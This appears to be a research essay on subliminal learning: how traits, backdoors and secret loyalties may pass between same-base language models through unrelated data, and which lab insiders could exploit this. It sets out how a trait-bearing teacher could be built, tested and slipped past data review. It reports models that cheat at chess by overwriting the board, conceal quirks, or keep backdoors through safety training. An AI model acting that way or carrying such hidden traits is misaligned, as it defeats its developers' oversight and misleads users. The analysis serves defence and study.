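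The greater variety of DeepSeek's data makes the comparison much less certain. The teacher wrote all 500,000 lists in response to nearly the same request, each time with an instruction to love cats in its context. A reasoning model with an odd disposition might show it at far fewer points in a mathematical proof. DeepSeek's filtering and its inclusion of other kinds of samples could weaken the signal further.

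With specialist teachers, a smaller part of the data would be affected. If six specialists each wrote an equal share of 600,000 samples and one of them had the trait, 100,000 samples would come from that specialist. That number is between the 25,800 lists that had almost no effect under full fine-tuning and the 500,000 that had a strong effect. Those experiments contained no clean data.

Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how relevant their results are to production. They expect production datasets to be larger and more varied than theirs and to overlap more in meaning with the trait. They think these differences could strengthen transmission, but they did not test this, and the dilution results suggest that variety could also weaken it. Some of their methods are realistic, such as training on the teacher's probabilities. However, restricting LoRA to the model's attention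 layers strengthened transmission in their experiments, and labs do not normally do this. Their backdoor needed far more data when the student learned from sampled text.

Askin and colleagues cite one case from a production pipeline in which a model had learned to cheat for reward. Removing the episodes of cheating from the data did not remove the misalignment that appeared later. This suggests that filtering by content can also fail outside toy experiments, but it does not show that data unrelated in meaning to the misalignment transmitted it.

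### Later training

Distillation is seldom the last stage of training. R1 had another round of reinforcement learning afterwards, and Assistant 2 would probably get similar training. A trait would have to survive this later training to appear in the finished product, but no published experiment appears to have put a student with a subliminally acquired trait through ordinary supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

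The closest evidence suggests that later training can undo much of a model's misalignment. Askin and colleagues took models that had become misaligned through direct training on harmful answers and distilled a well-behaved teacher into them. All three forms of distillation brought misalignment back close to its original level, even though the prompts were not specifically about safety. Direct fine-tuning on good answers also worked, even when those answers concerned a different kind of task from the harmful ones. However, a misaligned teacher passed on only part of its misalignment to a well-behaved student. The researchers suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training made them easier to realign than to misalign.

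If this carries over, clean data added after the distillation would weaken a hidden tendency to give harmful answers, because good answers contradict it. It is less clear that such data would remove other traits, such as a liking for owls, because most training data has no bearing on them. A backdoor could be even harder to remove, because ordinary examples may never contain its trigger. Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors they had trained directly into models could persist through safety training.

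Vo and colleagues tested whether the trait persists through a chain of students. An owl-loving teacher wrote number lists, a fresh copy of the base model trained on the lists that passed the filter, and this student then wrote the lists for the next fresh copy. The share of answers that named owls fell from 100% for the teachers to 55.6% for the first student and 21.1% for the tenth. The untrained model never named owls in 300 answers. The internal shift faded more slowly, and the tenth student still showed more than half of the teacher's shift.

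Each student started from the base again, so the experiment does not show how further training affects a trait already in a model's weights. It is relevant to self-retraining, since restarting from the base weakened the preference but did not remove it. The preference might fade faster in other chains, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers for how much usable data they produced.

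Reinforcement learning could introduce a new trait as well as weaken an old one. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model with a trait in its system prompt or weights judge a student's answers. They used GRPO, in which the student writes several answers to a prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The student could acquire the trait from the judge's rankings alone, but this stopped when the researchers removed the difference between this judge's rewards and those of another judge. This partly answers the question raised by DeepSeek's use of V3 as a judge, since many verdicts together can apparently transmit a trait.

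Many rewards in a reasoning pipeline come from fixed checks instead, such as whether a program passes its tests. These checks have no preferences to pass on. They also don't directly reward or penalize a trait that doesn't affect the result, so such a trait might persist through training or fade by chance as the weights change.

### Weighing these limits against the shared base

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student fully fine-tuned on 25,800 lists from a Qwen teacher named cats about as rarely as the Llama student did after LoRA training on a million. An unfavourable training method can therefore limit the transmission of a preference about as much as an unrelated base does.

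Training on about twenty times as many number lists overcame the effect of full fine-tuning, but the large gap between the Qwen and Llama students remained with a million lists. An unrelated base is therefore harder to overcome when the training data is number lists or other sampled text. In soft-label distillation, a shared base gave small models no consistent advantage, so the other limits probably matter more there.

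In a same-lineage pipeline the bases already match, so dilution and later training are the most plausible obstacles to transmitting a simple preference. They may well stop many traits that would pass easily in an experiment. But there is much less evidence that a lab can rely on them than there is for the effect of a different base, because nobody has measured what share of the data must be affected for transmission at production scale, or followed a subliminally acquired trait through the rest of post-training.

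## What building a trait-bearing teacher requires

Assistant 1 and Assistant 2 share a base, but Assistant 1 presumably has no hidden trait to pass on. To exploit the shared base, someone would first have to give a model the trait. Researchers have done this by describing the trait in a system prompt, adding a steering vector to the model's activations while it writes, or fine-tuning the model. These methods require different access and leave different records.

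| Teacher | What the builder has to control | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompted** | The instructions the model receives while it writes | Request logs that contain the prompt |
| **Steered** | The model's activations while it writes | The vector and the code that applied it |
| **Fine-tuned** | A training run and the weights it produces | Training data, job records and a new checkpoint |

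### What each kind of teacher can carry

A prompted teacher is the easiest to make, because the builder only has to send requests to the right model. But it can transmit only a narrow range of traits. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, students did not acquire the four animal preferences that could not be steered at all, although Feng and colleagues later transmitted two of them by training the students differently. A preference for peacocks could be steered easily, but students acquired it only after longer training.

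Whether a prompted teacher transmits its trait also depends on the model. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tested prompted teachers in four open chat models, each with students from the same model. Only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed on animal preferences to a meaningful degree. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), students of an owl-loving teacher named owls in at most 2% of their answers, and other animals became more likely by a similar factor. A person who can only write prompts might therefore use the same model for teacher and student and still transmit nothing.

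Steering requires deeper access. Commercial interfaces don't normally let a customer change a model's activations, so the builder needs the weights or control of the software that runs the model. But a steered teacher can transmit more than a prompted one. Morgulis and Hewitt optimised vectors to make a model produce a chosen statement, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". In all four models, students trained on the steered model's number lists gave the statement a higher probability than control students did. Prompted teachers did not produce this result. The probability was still low even in the students of steered teachers, so most of them would rarely have produced the statement.

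The steered teachers also passed on traits when the students were trained with full fine-tuning or plain SGD, both of which had prevented transmission from prompted teachers in some earlier experiments. A defence that works against a prompted teacher may therefore fail against a steered one.

Fine-tuning can teach a model something that no prompt would bring out. It usually requires training data, computing power and storage for the new weights. A commercial fine-tuning service can supply the computing power and storage, as OpenAI's did for Cloud and colleagues, but the provider then holds the teacher and a record of how the customer made it.

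Dubiński and colleagues tested whether prompts could replace fine-tuning for two skills, letter counting and a prediction task. The best instruction they tried raised letter-counting accuracy only from 27.3% to 29.8%. On the prediction task, a model prompted with 128 worked examples still did worse than always giving the average answer. A prompted teacher could hardly have passed on either skill, since it would not have had the skill.

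### Experiments with complex traits

In October 2026, Dubiński and colleagues reported the most ambitious attempts so far to transmit complex traits. In every attempt, the teacher and student shared a base model, and the researchers removed direct references to the trait from the data.

| Trait | What it took to make the teacher | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random network (R²) | 50,000 examples | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
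| Counting letters | 39,600 examples | 97.6% | 44.1% | 27.3% for the original model |
| Answering in French after a woman's name | About 2,500 examples | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% without a woman's name |
| Cheating at chess | A steering vector, found over about 1,400 games | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% for the original model |

The random network is a tiny neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. Because its weights are random, its rule is arbitrary and cannot have appeared in any language model's pretraining data. R² measures how much of the variation in the correct answers a model's predictions account for. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always gives the average answer scores 0.

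The student scored 0.38, so it had learned part of a rule it had never seen in use. It also beat the linear formula, which suggests that it had picked up some of the rule's nonlinear structure. However, this was the best result from three random networks. With the other two, students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas for those networks, although their teachers were just as accurate. The experiment shows that a student can acquire an entirely new skill this way, but how much it learns varies from one arbitrary rule to the next.

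The French experiment tests whether a condition can pass to a student along with a behaviour. The students never answered in French when the question contained a man's name or no name, so they had learned the condition and not a general liking for French. They also answered in French 20.2% of the time when the question contained a woman's name that was absent from the teacher's training. Results varied widely across three repetitions, each with its own teacher and student. The three students answered in French 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of the time, an average of 23.5%.

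In the chess test, the opponent is a strong chess program and a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. The steered teacher won 90.6% of its games, and its students, trained only on numbers, won 43.2%. Students of unsteered teachers, or of teachers steered in random directions, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. The original model already cheated occasionally, so the training strengthened an existing tendency in the students, which may be easier than instilling a new one.

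The student fell short of its teacher in every experiment, keeping between about a quarter and a little over half of the teacher's advantage over the original model, or over zero where there was no meaningful starting score. The student did better in a second version of the letter-counting experiment, where it reached 59.8%, but that version used a training setup that labs do not normally choose. The French experiment also used a favourable setup and favourably selected data. Losses in an ordinary pipeline would probably be larger.

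### Sampled text and probabilities

Three of the four main results, all except letter counting, depend on the student learning from the teacher's probabilities. When Dubiński and colleagues instead trained a student on text sampled from the random-network teacher, its R² was 0.00. The student learned only the format of the skill, answering with four whole numbers, which the original model almost never did.

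The French behaviour did pass through sampled text, but only with 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000. The student gave its first French answer to a question with a woman's name after about 3.4 million training examples. The rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training. The larger experiment also used a steered teacher instead of a fine-tuned one and trained the student differently, so it isn't a clean comparison of text with probabilities. It does show that a steering vector can carry a conditional behaviour, which might have seemed too complicated for a single direction.

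A builder who can influence only a lab's sampled text therefore has much less reason to expect a complex trait to transfer than one who can put a teacher into a soft-label distillation run. The second builder has to get the teacher, or a stored copy of its probabilities, into the training system, which takes a different kind of access from adding text to a dataset.

A complex trait does not always need this much data. In the letter-counting case, 11,000 sampled answers were enough to improve the student. The original model could already count letters to some extent, and Dubiński and colleagues suggest that subliminal transmission may amplify traits a model already has.

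### What a teacher shows and what it passes on

A builder could try to avoid these losses by choosing the teacher with the strongest trait, which works to some extent. In the number experiments of *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, teachers with a stronger preference generally had students with a stronger preference, all else being equal. The teacher's preference also predicted transmission about as well as the effect of a steering vector did, and was much easier to measure.

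It was a worse guide when Tang, Anand and Paulo used soft-label distillation. They fine-tuned teachers on documents that presented bears as the animal people love most, and varied how the documents expressed this. Some teachers had nearly the same preference for bears but passed on substantially different amounts of it. One change to the documents strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened the student's. The researchers conclude that predicting what a teacher will pass on requires looking at its training data as well as its behaviour.

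Kim and Choi found a clearer separation between the two in their experiments with reinforcement learning judges. When they built other judges with the same preference from different data, or on a different model, they detected no transfer. Those judges' preferences affected the scores of different texts. The results also varied between students, as one pair of traits passed to one student but the estimate for another was negative.

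The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, cities, animals and other things, and measured how the student's probability changed for all 30 options in each category. A teacher that favoured emerald, for example, could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 evaluations, at least one other option gained more than the one the teacher favoured. In 508 of them, the options that gained more included one from the same group as the teacher's, such as a similar colour or a city in the same region.

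Zhao and Zhong mainly measured relative gains, which can be large for an answer that remains unlikely, but they report that the pattern persisted when they ranked the answers by final probability. Their teachers and students always started from the same checkpoint, so a mismatch between bases cannot explain the pattern. A builder who aimed at one trait could therefore easily get a neighbouring one, even when the teacher and student share a base.

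### The cost of testing a teacher

The builder can't be certain in advance which trait a student will acquire or how strong it will be, so they would have to train students and examine them. One student would not be enough, because the threefold range in the French experiment came from repeating the same procedure with different random seeds. Complex behaviour is also slow to measure. Dubiński and colleagues played 64 games with each chess student, and with that many games a cheating rate near 58% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

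*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* used roughly 70,000 student runs for its hard-label comparison between base models. This was a wide scientific survey, and a builder with one base and one trait would need far fewer runs. But most of those runs used a model with 160 million weights. The chess students had 27 billion, about 170 times as many, and training compute per token rises roughly in proportion. Frontier models are likely to be larger still.

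Rehearsing on a small or public model would be cheaper but unreliable, because under the shared-base condition a result in one base is weak evidence about another. Kim and Choi's judges lost their effect when the researchers rebuilt them on a different model, and base models differ in how well they transmit and pick up traits. A builder whose target is a private base would therefore have to test on copies of that base. Unless the weights have leaked, those tests have to run on the lab's own systems, where they use its computers and may leave job records, datasets and checkpoints. If the lab publishes its base weights, the builder can test outside the lab.

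The need for tests is perhaps the clearest way the condition hinders an insider whose pipeline already meets it, but the obstacle is modest. Training a few students with LoRA on a few thousand number lists takes only small jobs, and a lab that runs many experiments a day might not notice a few more. The records of these jobs matter mainly to an investigator who already has a reason to look. Skipping the tests is also risky, because a failed attempt leaves many of the same traces as a successful one.

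Small tests would not settle the matter either, unless they also reproduced the dilution and later training that a production model goes through.

### Evidence in the data and the student

Even after a builder deletes the prompt, vector or checkpoint, the teacher's outputs can still contain evidence of it. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* reports that an investigator can recover a teacher's hidden prompt from its data, even when students trained on that data barely change, so a dataset may expose a builder whose attempt failed. A chat model asked to work out the prompt produced only generic guesses, so an ordinary AI reviewer could miss what a more specialised method finds.

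Steered teachers can be exposed in a similar way. Morgulis and Hewitt froze the original model and trained a single vector to reproduce the steered teacher's number lists, and the result closely resembled the vector used to steer the teacher. When they added the trained vector to the model and asked neutral questions, another model could accurately summarise the hidden bias from the answers. This worked even for whole statements that students seldom produced. The method requires the model's weights, so a lab is much better placed than an outsider to inspect data from its own private model.

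A fine-tuned teacher may hide a trait that its students reveal. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes teachers that have a quirk and conceal it when asked. Students trained on their outputs disclosed the quirk, often in great detail. In one case, where the quirk was an increasingly peppy manner, the researchers never saw the teacher explain it unprompted in reply to general questions. Only six training samples attributed the behaviour to anyone, always to other characters. They conclude that the students learned about it largely through subliminal transmission.

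A student's confession rate rises, peaks and then falls as training continues. The proposed explanation is that the student learns the quirk faster than it learns to conceal it. A lab could therefore test a suspected teacher by training a student on its outputs and questioning the student at several points during training. If the lab questioned only the finished student, it might miss the period when the student confessed most often.

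The trait may also be visible in the student's weights. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained vision-language models on number lists and developed a way to read the trait from the weights of a single student. The method identified the trait in nearly every student, including traits that never showed in the images the researchers generated with the student's help. These traits were topics and preferences, such as animals, so the results don't show whether the method would work for a conditional behaviour.

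All these methods have worked in research settings, on models where the researchers knew or suspected there was something to find. They make it riskier for an insider to leave a teacher's data behind, but only if the lab keeps the data and checks it.

### Evidence on secret loyalties

Many security researchers worry most about secret loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as a disposition that someone has deliberately given a model to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it to users, operators or auditors. The actor could be a government, a company or an individual, such as an executive at the lab. A narrowly loyal model might take one fixed action when given a password, while a broadly loyal one would look for ways to help the actor in every conversation and choose its own actions.

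No one appears to have shown in published work that a secret loyalty of either kind can pass from one model to another through unrelated data. The research agenda lists whether subliminal transmission extends to goal-directed loyalty as an open question. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with narrow loyalties, but they trained the loyalty in directly.

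Dubiński and colleagues chose their tasks as proxies for traits like loyalty because loyalty is difficult to produce and measure reliably. The French experiment resembles a loyalty because it has a trigger, and the chess experiment does because the model breaks rules to reach a goal. Neither student served anyone's interests or had to hide what it was doing. The results make it more plausible that a narrow, triggered loyalty could pass between models with the same base, but they give much less reason to expect that a broad loyalty would.

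Experiments with political and religious sympathies are closer in subject to loyalty. The post *subliminal learning across models* reports that a liking for the United Kingdom, New York City or Stalin can pass between model families through ordinary-looking text. A student that names the UK as its favourite country is still far from one that secretly works for the British government. But the shared-base condition offers little protection in these experiments, which are the closest in subject to loyalty.

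People who study the problem disagree about how large the remaining gap is. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it large. It cites a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give a model a simple backdoor, and argues that a loyalty would probably need considerably more data, since the model has to pursue someone's interests in situations its training never covered. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that a short prompt could make a capable model act as a secret agent because it already knows who the major governments are, what they want and how a disloyal employee behaves. Training would then only have to attach that role to a cue. The post's author accepted that the model already has this knowledge, but thought a lasting disposition to act on it would be harder to instil.

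Subliminal experiments give each side some support. Students trained only on numbers showed more of an existing tendency to cheat, which fits the commenter's view that training can draw on what a model already has. But an instruction that works as a prompt does not necessarily transmit, as the failures with whole statements show. Even if a prompt could create a loyal teacher, its students might not learn any of that loyalty.

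They might also learn the wrong loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers an attacker who tries to make a model favour Kim Jong Un and ends up with one that supports authoritarian governments in general, which would be much easier to notice. The post finds little sign of this in the experiments so far, most of which looked at openly trained loyalties or simple sympathies. Zhao and Zhong's results give more reason to expect it when the signal is hidden in unrelated data, since their students often moved towards a trait close to the teacher's. Nobody has tested whether this happens with political leaders as it does with shades of green.

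## Which insiders the condition would stop

An insider who wants to pass on a trait through unrelated data needs a teacher with the same base model as the student, a way to give that teacher the trait, and a way to get the data into the student's training set. The result also has to get past the lab's review. Insiders start with different parts of this depending on their jobs.

The table applies the experimental findings to the typical permissions of four roles. Its conclusions are inferences, because nobody has tested these roles directly. They assume that the lab keeps its base weights private, trains on sampled text and reuses its current base for the next model.

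| Role | What the person already has | Main obstacle | Would it help if transmission needed no shared base? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data contractor without model access** | A small route into the training data | The shared base | Yes, because a teacher built on a public model would do |
| **Employee with inference access only** | Text from a model on the right base | The route into the training data | Hardly, because the employee still could not add data |
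| **Post-training researcher who can tune the current base** | The base, the means to build a teacher, and often some influence over the data | The lab's review | Only around a change of base |
| **Person who controls the production model that writes the data** | A model whose outputs already go into training | The teacher, since the lab tests this model and many people use it | Only once the lab moves to a new base |

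Of the four insiders, the condition clearly stops only the contractor. The signal in the number lists comes from a particular model's weights, so nobody can write suitable lists by hand, and a contractor without the lab's model is in much the same position as an outsider. The condition blocks only this method, since text with an open bias, or with faint traces of one, can influence a student on any base model.

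Real contractors may have more access than the table assumes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes platforms on which contractors talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback. Anthropic had not considered these platforms "as a risk surface" in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low. The oversight concerned dangerous biological information, not hidden traits, but it shows that a lab can misjudge what its contractors can access. If a contractor can both prompt the lab's model and write training data, the shared-base requirement is no longer the main obstacle.

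An employee with inference access can prompt a teacher on the right base, although prompted teachers pass on only a narrow range of traits. The teacher's text has no effect until it enters a training run, so a lab can block this employee by keeping permission to use a model separate from permission to add training data. Monitoring internal use may also help. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These measures are a response to misbehaving agents, but the monitoring records could also help an investigator find out who prompted a model to write suspicious data.

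The post-training researcher meets the condition through ordinary work. In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret changes to AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to training pipelines, data and weights, and attract less attention than executives. They also judge, without measuring it, that labs probably vet post-training data less strictly than pretraining data, because companies expect outsiders to poison public web pages and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. If they are right, data vetting, the main obstacle for this role, is weaker than it should be.

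The condition mostly delays the researcher. Nobody can build a teacher on Base B until the lab has pretrained it, and number lists from a teacher on Base A would probably have little effect on a model built on Base B. But the researcher gets access to Base B when post-training starts, which is also when the lab needs new data.

A person who controls the production model has the easiest route, because the lab itself feeds the model's outputs into training. The hard part is giving the trait to a model that the lab evaluates before using it. Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives deserve particular scrutiny here. Senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to check them.

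The condition therefore does most to stop the person with the least access. The table covers only people acting alone, but two people who cooperate can combine their permissions. A lab that assesses its staff one by one may therefore overestimate how much the condition protects it.

### The redundancy objection

A sceptic could argue that capable insiders have no use for subliminal transmission. An insider who can alter the production teacher already controls a compromised model, and one who can add training data could add examples that teach the trait openly, which works on any base model. If so, the shared-base condition restricts a method that few insiders would choose.

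The point about the production teacher is convincing if people use the altered model, but less so if the model has no users. For example, DeepSeek's specialist models generated training data for V3.2, and a trait in one of them would affect V3.2's users only if it reached V3.2. The point is also weaker if the lab is about to retire the altered model or the insider expects to lose access to it, because a student could remain in service after the model and the insider are gone.

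The point about open data depends on efficiency, and here the evidence favours the sceptic. Dubiński and colleagues used about 2,500 open examples to teach a teacher model to answer in French after a woman's name. They used roughly 1,800 times as many sampled number lists to pass a much weaker form of the behaviour to a student model. The two training runs differed in other ways, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but open examples were clearly more efficient for teaching this behaviour.

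The usual reply is that efficiency does not matter if a reviewer rejects the examples. French answers to English questions about women would stand out to anyone who looked through the dataset, while lists of numbers would contain nothing objectionable. Banerjee and Aarne similarly consider poisoned data somewhat easier to detect when it contains the trigger in plain text, and they worry more about disguised data. Their main example is *Phantom Transfer*, a study in which a language model failed to filter out poisoned samples even though the researchers had told it how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced.

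That example supports the reply by showing that content review can fail, but it also gives the sceptic a new argument. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al.) showed that preferences can pass between model families through filtered prose. Banerjee and Aarne also cite experiments in which a model acquired a trigger and a harmful behaviour although neither appeared in its training data. Disguised data therefore does not always depend on a shared base, and an insider who wanted to avoid content review could use data that works without one.

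Unrelated data can also look suspicious for reasons other than its content. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a number list can still ask why an assistant needs millions of such lists, who made them and which model wrote them. Everyday answers look less suspicious, and far fewer of them were enough to improve a student's letter counting. The reply is therefore strongest for data the pipeline would have produced anyway, such as the answers of a production teacher, because nobody has to add anything unusual and a check of the content alone would find little.

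However, students acquired complex traits only partly even in favourable experiments, and dilution and later training could weaken a trait further. Such an unreliable trait would be of limited use to an insider who needs the model to act on one particular occasion. But a model that sometimes follows a hidden rule is still a serious failure for the lab.

The objection is therefore strongest at a lab that reviews its data loosely, because an insider there has little reason to accept the losses. At a lab that checks content carefully but trusts text from its own models, data unrelated to the trait may be one of the few kinds that get through, and weak transmission may be the best an insider can achieve. The shared-base condition would matter more there, because it restricts a method that the content check does not.

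### How long a trait lasts

The condition may limit how long a trait lasts more than whether it enters the lab's assistants. Suppose a lab builds Assistants 1 through 4 on Base A and Assistant 5 on Base B, and a trait passes from Assistant 1 to Assistant 2. Only the step from Assistant 4 to Assistant 5 breaks the condition.

The ten-student chains of Vo and colleagues are the closest to those first steps. The owl preference weakened most in the first generation, the only step that changed the kind of training data, from text about owls to numbers. The decline then slowed. The rate of owl answers in each generation averaged about 86% of the previous one's up to generation five, and about 93% from there to generation ten.

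The shift in the students' activations followed a more regular curve. In generation k, its size was roughly proportional to

k^(−0.11)

Each doubling of the number of generations multiplies the shift by 2^(−0.11), or about 0.93, a reduction of about 7%. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first seven generations, it predicted the next three to within 0.002 on a scale where the original teacher scores 1. If the curve held beyond that, the shift would still be 51% of the teacher's at generation 30 and 45% at generation 100.

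That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and a shift in activations may not produce any visible behaviour. Vo and colleagues say that ten generations cannot show whether the preference eventually disappears or settles at a low level. They also did not test whether a student that no longer names owls can still pass the preference on. Every student in their chains learned only from its predecessor, whereas a lab mixes data from many sources. They leave open whether traits would fade, interfere with each other or grow stronger with mixed data. Still, a lab is unlikely to build close to 30 successive models on one base. If its pipeline behaved like these chains, the lab would replace the base before the trait had faded completely.

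A trait could also grow from one generation to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a persona or belief, then trained a series of models, each on data from its predecessor. With supervised fine-tuning, most traits faded or stayed the same, and in the rare cases where one grew, the model's writing usually became less coherent. The data was ordinary text that could show the trait openly, so the experiments did not test subliminal transmission.

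The results differed for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to favour some answers over others. Traits could grow reliably when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own outputs, but the growth disappeared when they reset the model at the start of each cycle. A lab that restarts from its base model for each new assistant, as DeepSeek did for R1, may therefore keep a trait from building up, although restarting does not remove it. The lab would not have this protection if it kept training one model from release to release.

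No published experiment appears to have followed a trait along a chain that moves to a new base partway, but the single-step Pythia results suggest that the move would weaken the trait a great deal. Among runs that beat every control, the median gain was about 44 times smaller when teacher and student had bases that differed in both initial weights and data order than when they had the same base. In Vo and colleagues' chains, nine further generations on the same base reduced the rate of owl answers by a factor of only 2.6. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and measures, but it suggests that one fresh pretraining run weakens a simple preference more than many generations on the old base do, at least when the lab trains on sampled text. If the lab distils the old model's full probabilities into the new one, the trait may survive the change of base.

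How long a trait lasts may thus depend mostly on how long the lab keeps its base model. Several products can share one base, as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 did, and a lab can extend an old base instead of replacing it. The limit hardly matters for an insider who wants an effect within a few months.

The condition matters more to an insider who wants a lasting effect. They would need a new teacher, new tests and another route into the data for each new base, and each attempt gives the lab another chance to notice. Someone who has left the company cannot start again. Promptly removing access when people leave or change jobs is therefore more useful than it would be if a trait could pass undiminished from base to base.

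### Published commitments on insiders

The condition stops only insiders who cannot use the base, so it is no stronger than the lab's control over who can. Much of the published work on security at AI labs concerns theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights that prioritised reducing the number of people with access to sensitive systems. That measure would also reduce the number of people who can build a teacher on a private base.

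Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies and governments have given too little attention to integrity, the protection of a model against secret changes. They note that RAND's report gives labs a framework for preventing theft, but no equivalent sets security levels for integrity. Their recommendations include tamper-proof logs, insider-threat programmes, records of where training data came from, and signed checkpoints. They also want the US standards agency NIST to write voluntary security frameworks for AI models, and the government to organise simulated attacks on labs. Legal deterrence is also uncertain because, to their knowledge, no court has tested whether US computer-fraud law covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

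In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that one of its security standards was meant to stop. The standard belonged to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but on May 14 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the company first applied ASL-3 that same month, to Claude Opus 4.

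Despite the exclusion, Anthropic had published plans in October 2024 for defences against such people: an insider-threat programme, tighter division of access between roles, simulated insider attacks, and a rule that more than one person must authorise access to model weights. But it did not claim that the standard would stop a sophisticated insider. And because the standard was about the theft of weights, meeting it would not have shown that staff could not alter a model through its training data.

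Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a broader recommendation for the whole industry, which would apply once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Developers should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" would not be significantly enabled to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation covers unauthorised changes to models, and the controls should extend to the chief executive. It would therefore apply to all the insiders in the table, including the person who controls the production model. However, Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

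Anthropic's plans for itself are more limited. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on October 19, 2026, aims for an "eyes on everything" state by January 1, 2027. Anthropic would keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. One stated purpose is to make sure that insiders have not manipulated training. This goal is the most relevant to subliminal transmission, because good records could show which model wrote a dataset and which base that model had, even when the data looks harmless. The public description does not specify whether the records will contain this information.

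Anthropic also planned to review a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of former roadmap goals. The review looked for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that the review had found nothing that its existing checks were not already catching, and that it no longer ran the review routinely. A recent repeat on a sample of training data also flagged nothing.

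That result is reassuring about openly harmful data but much less informative about subliminal transmission. The goal was to find problems that Claude could detect, so a dataset with a hidden signal could still pass.

The same archive describes a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a specific set of weights. Anthropic developed it because attackers might one day modify a model after training. A lab that used such a tool when generating training data could confirm which model wrote each sample, and therefore which base the teacher had. The tool would not show whether the teacher's weights carried a hidden trait, so the lab would still have to test the teacher.

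*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that even leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. It proposes that companies report their insider defences mainly in confidence to regulators, because a malicious employee could exploit the details. Outsiders could not then judge how well a particular lab reviews its training data, although that review is the main obstacle for a post-training researcher.
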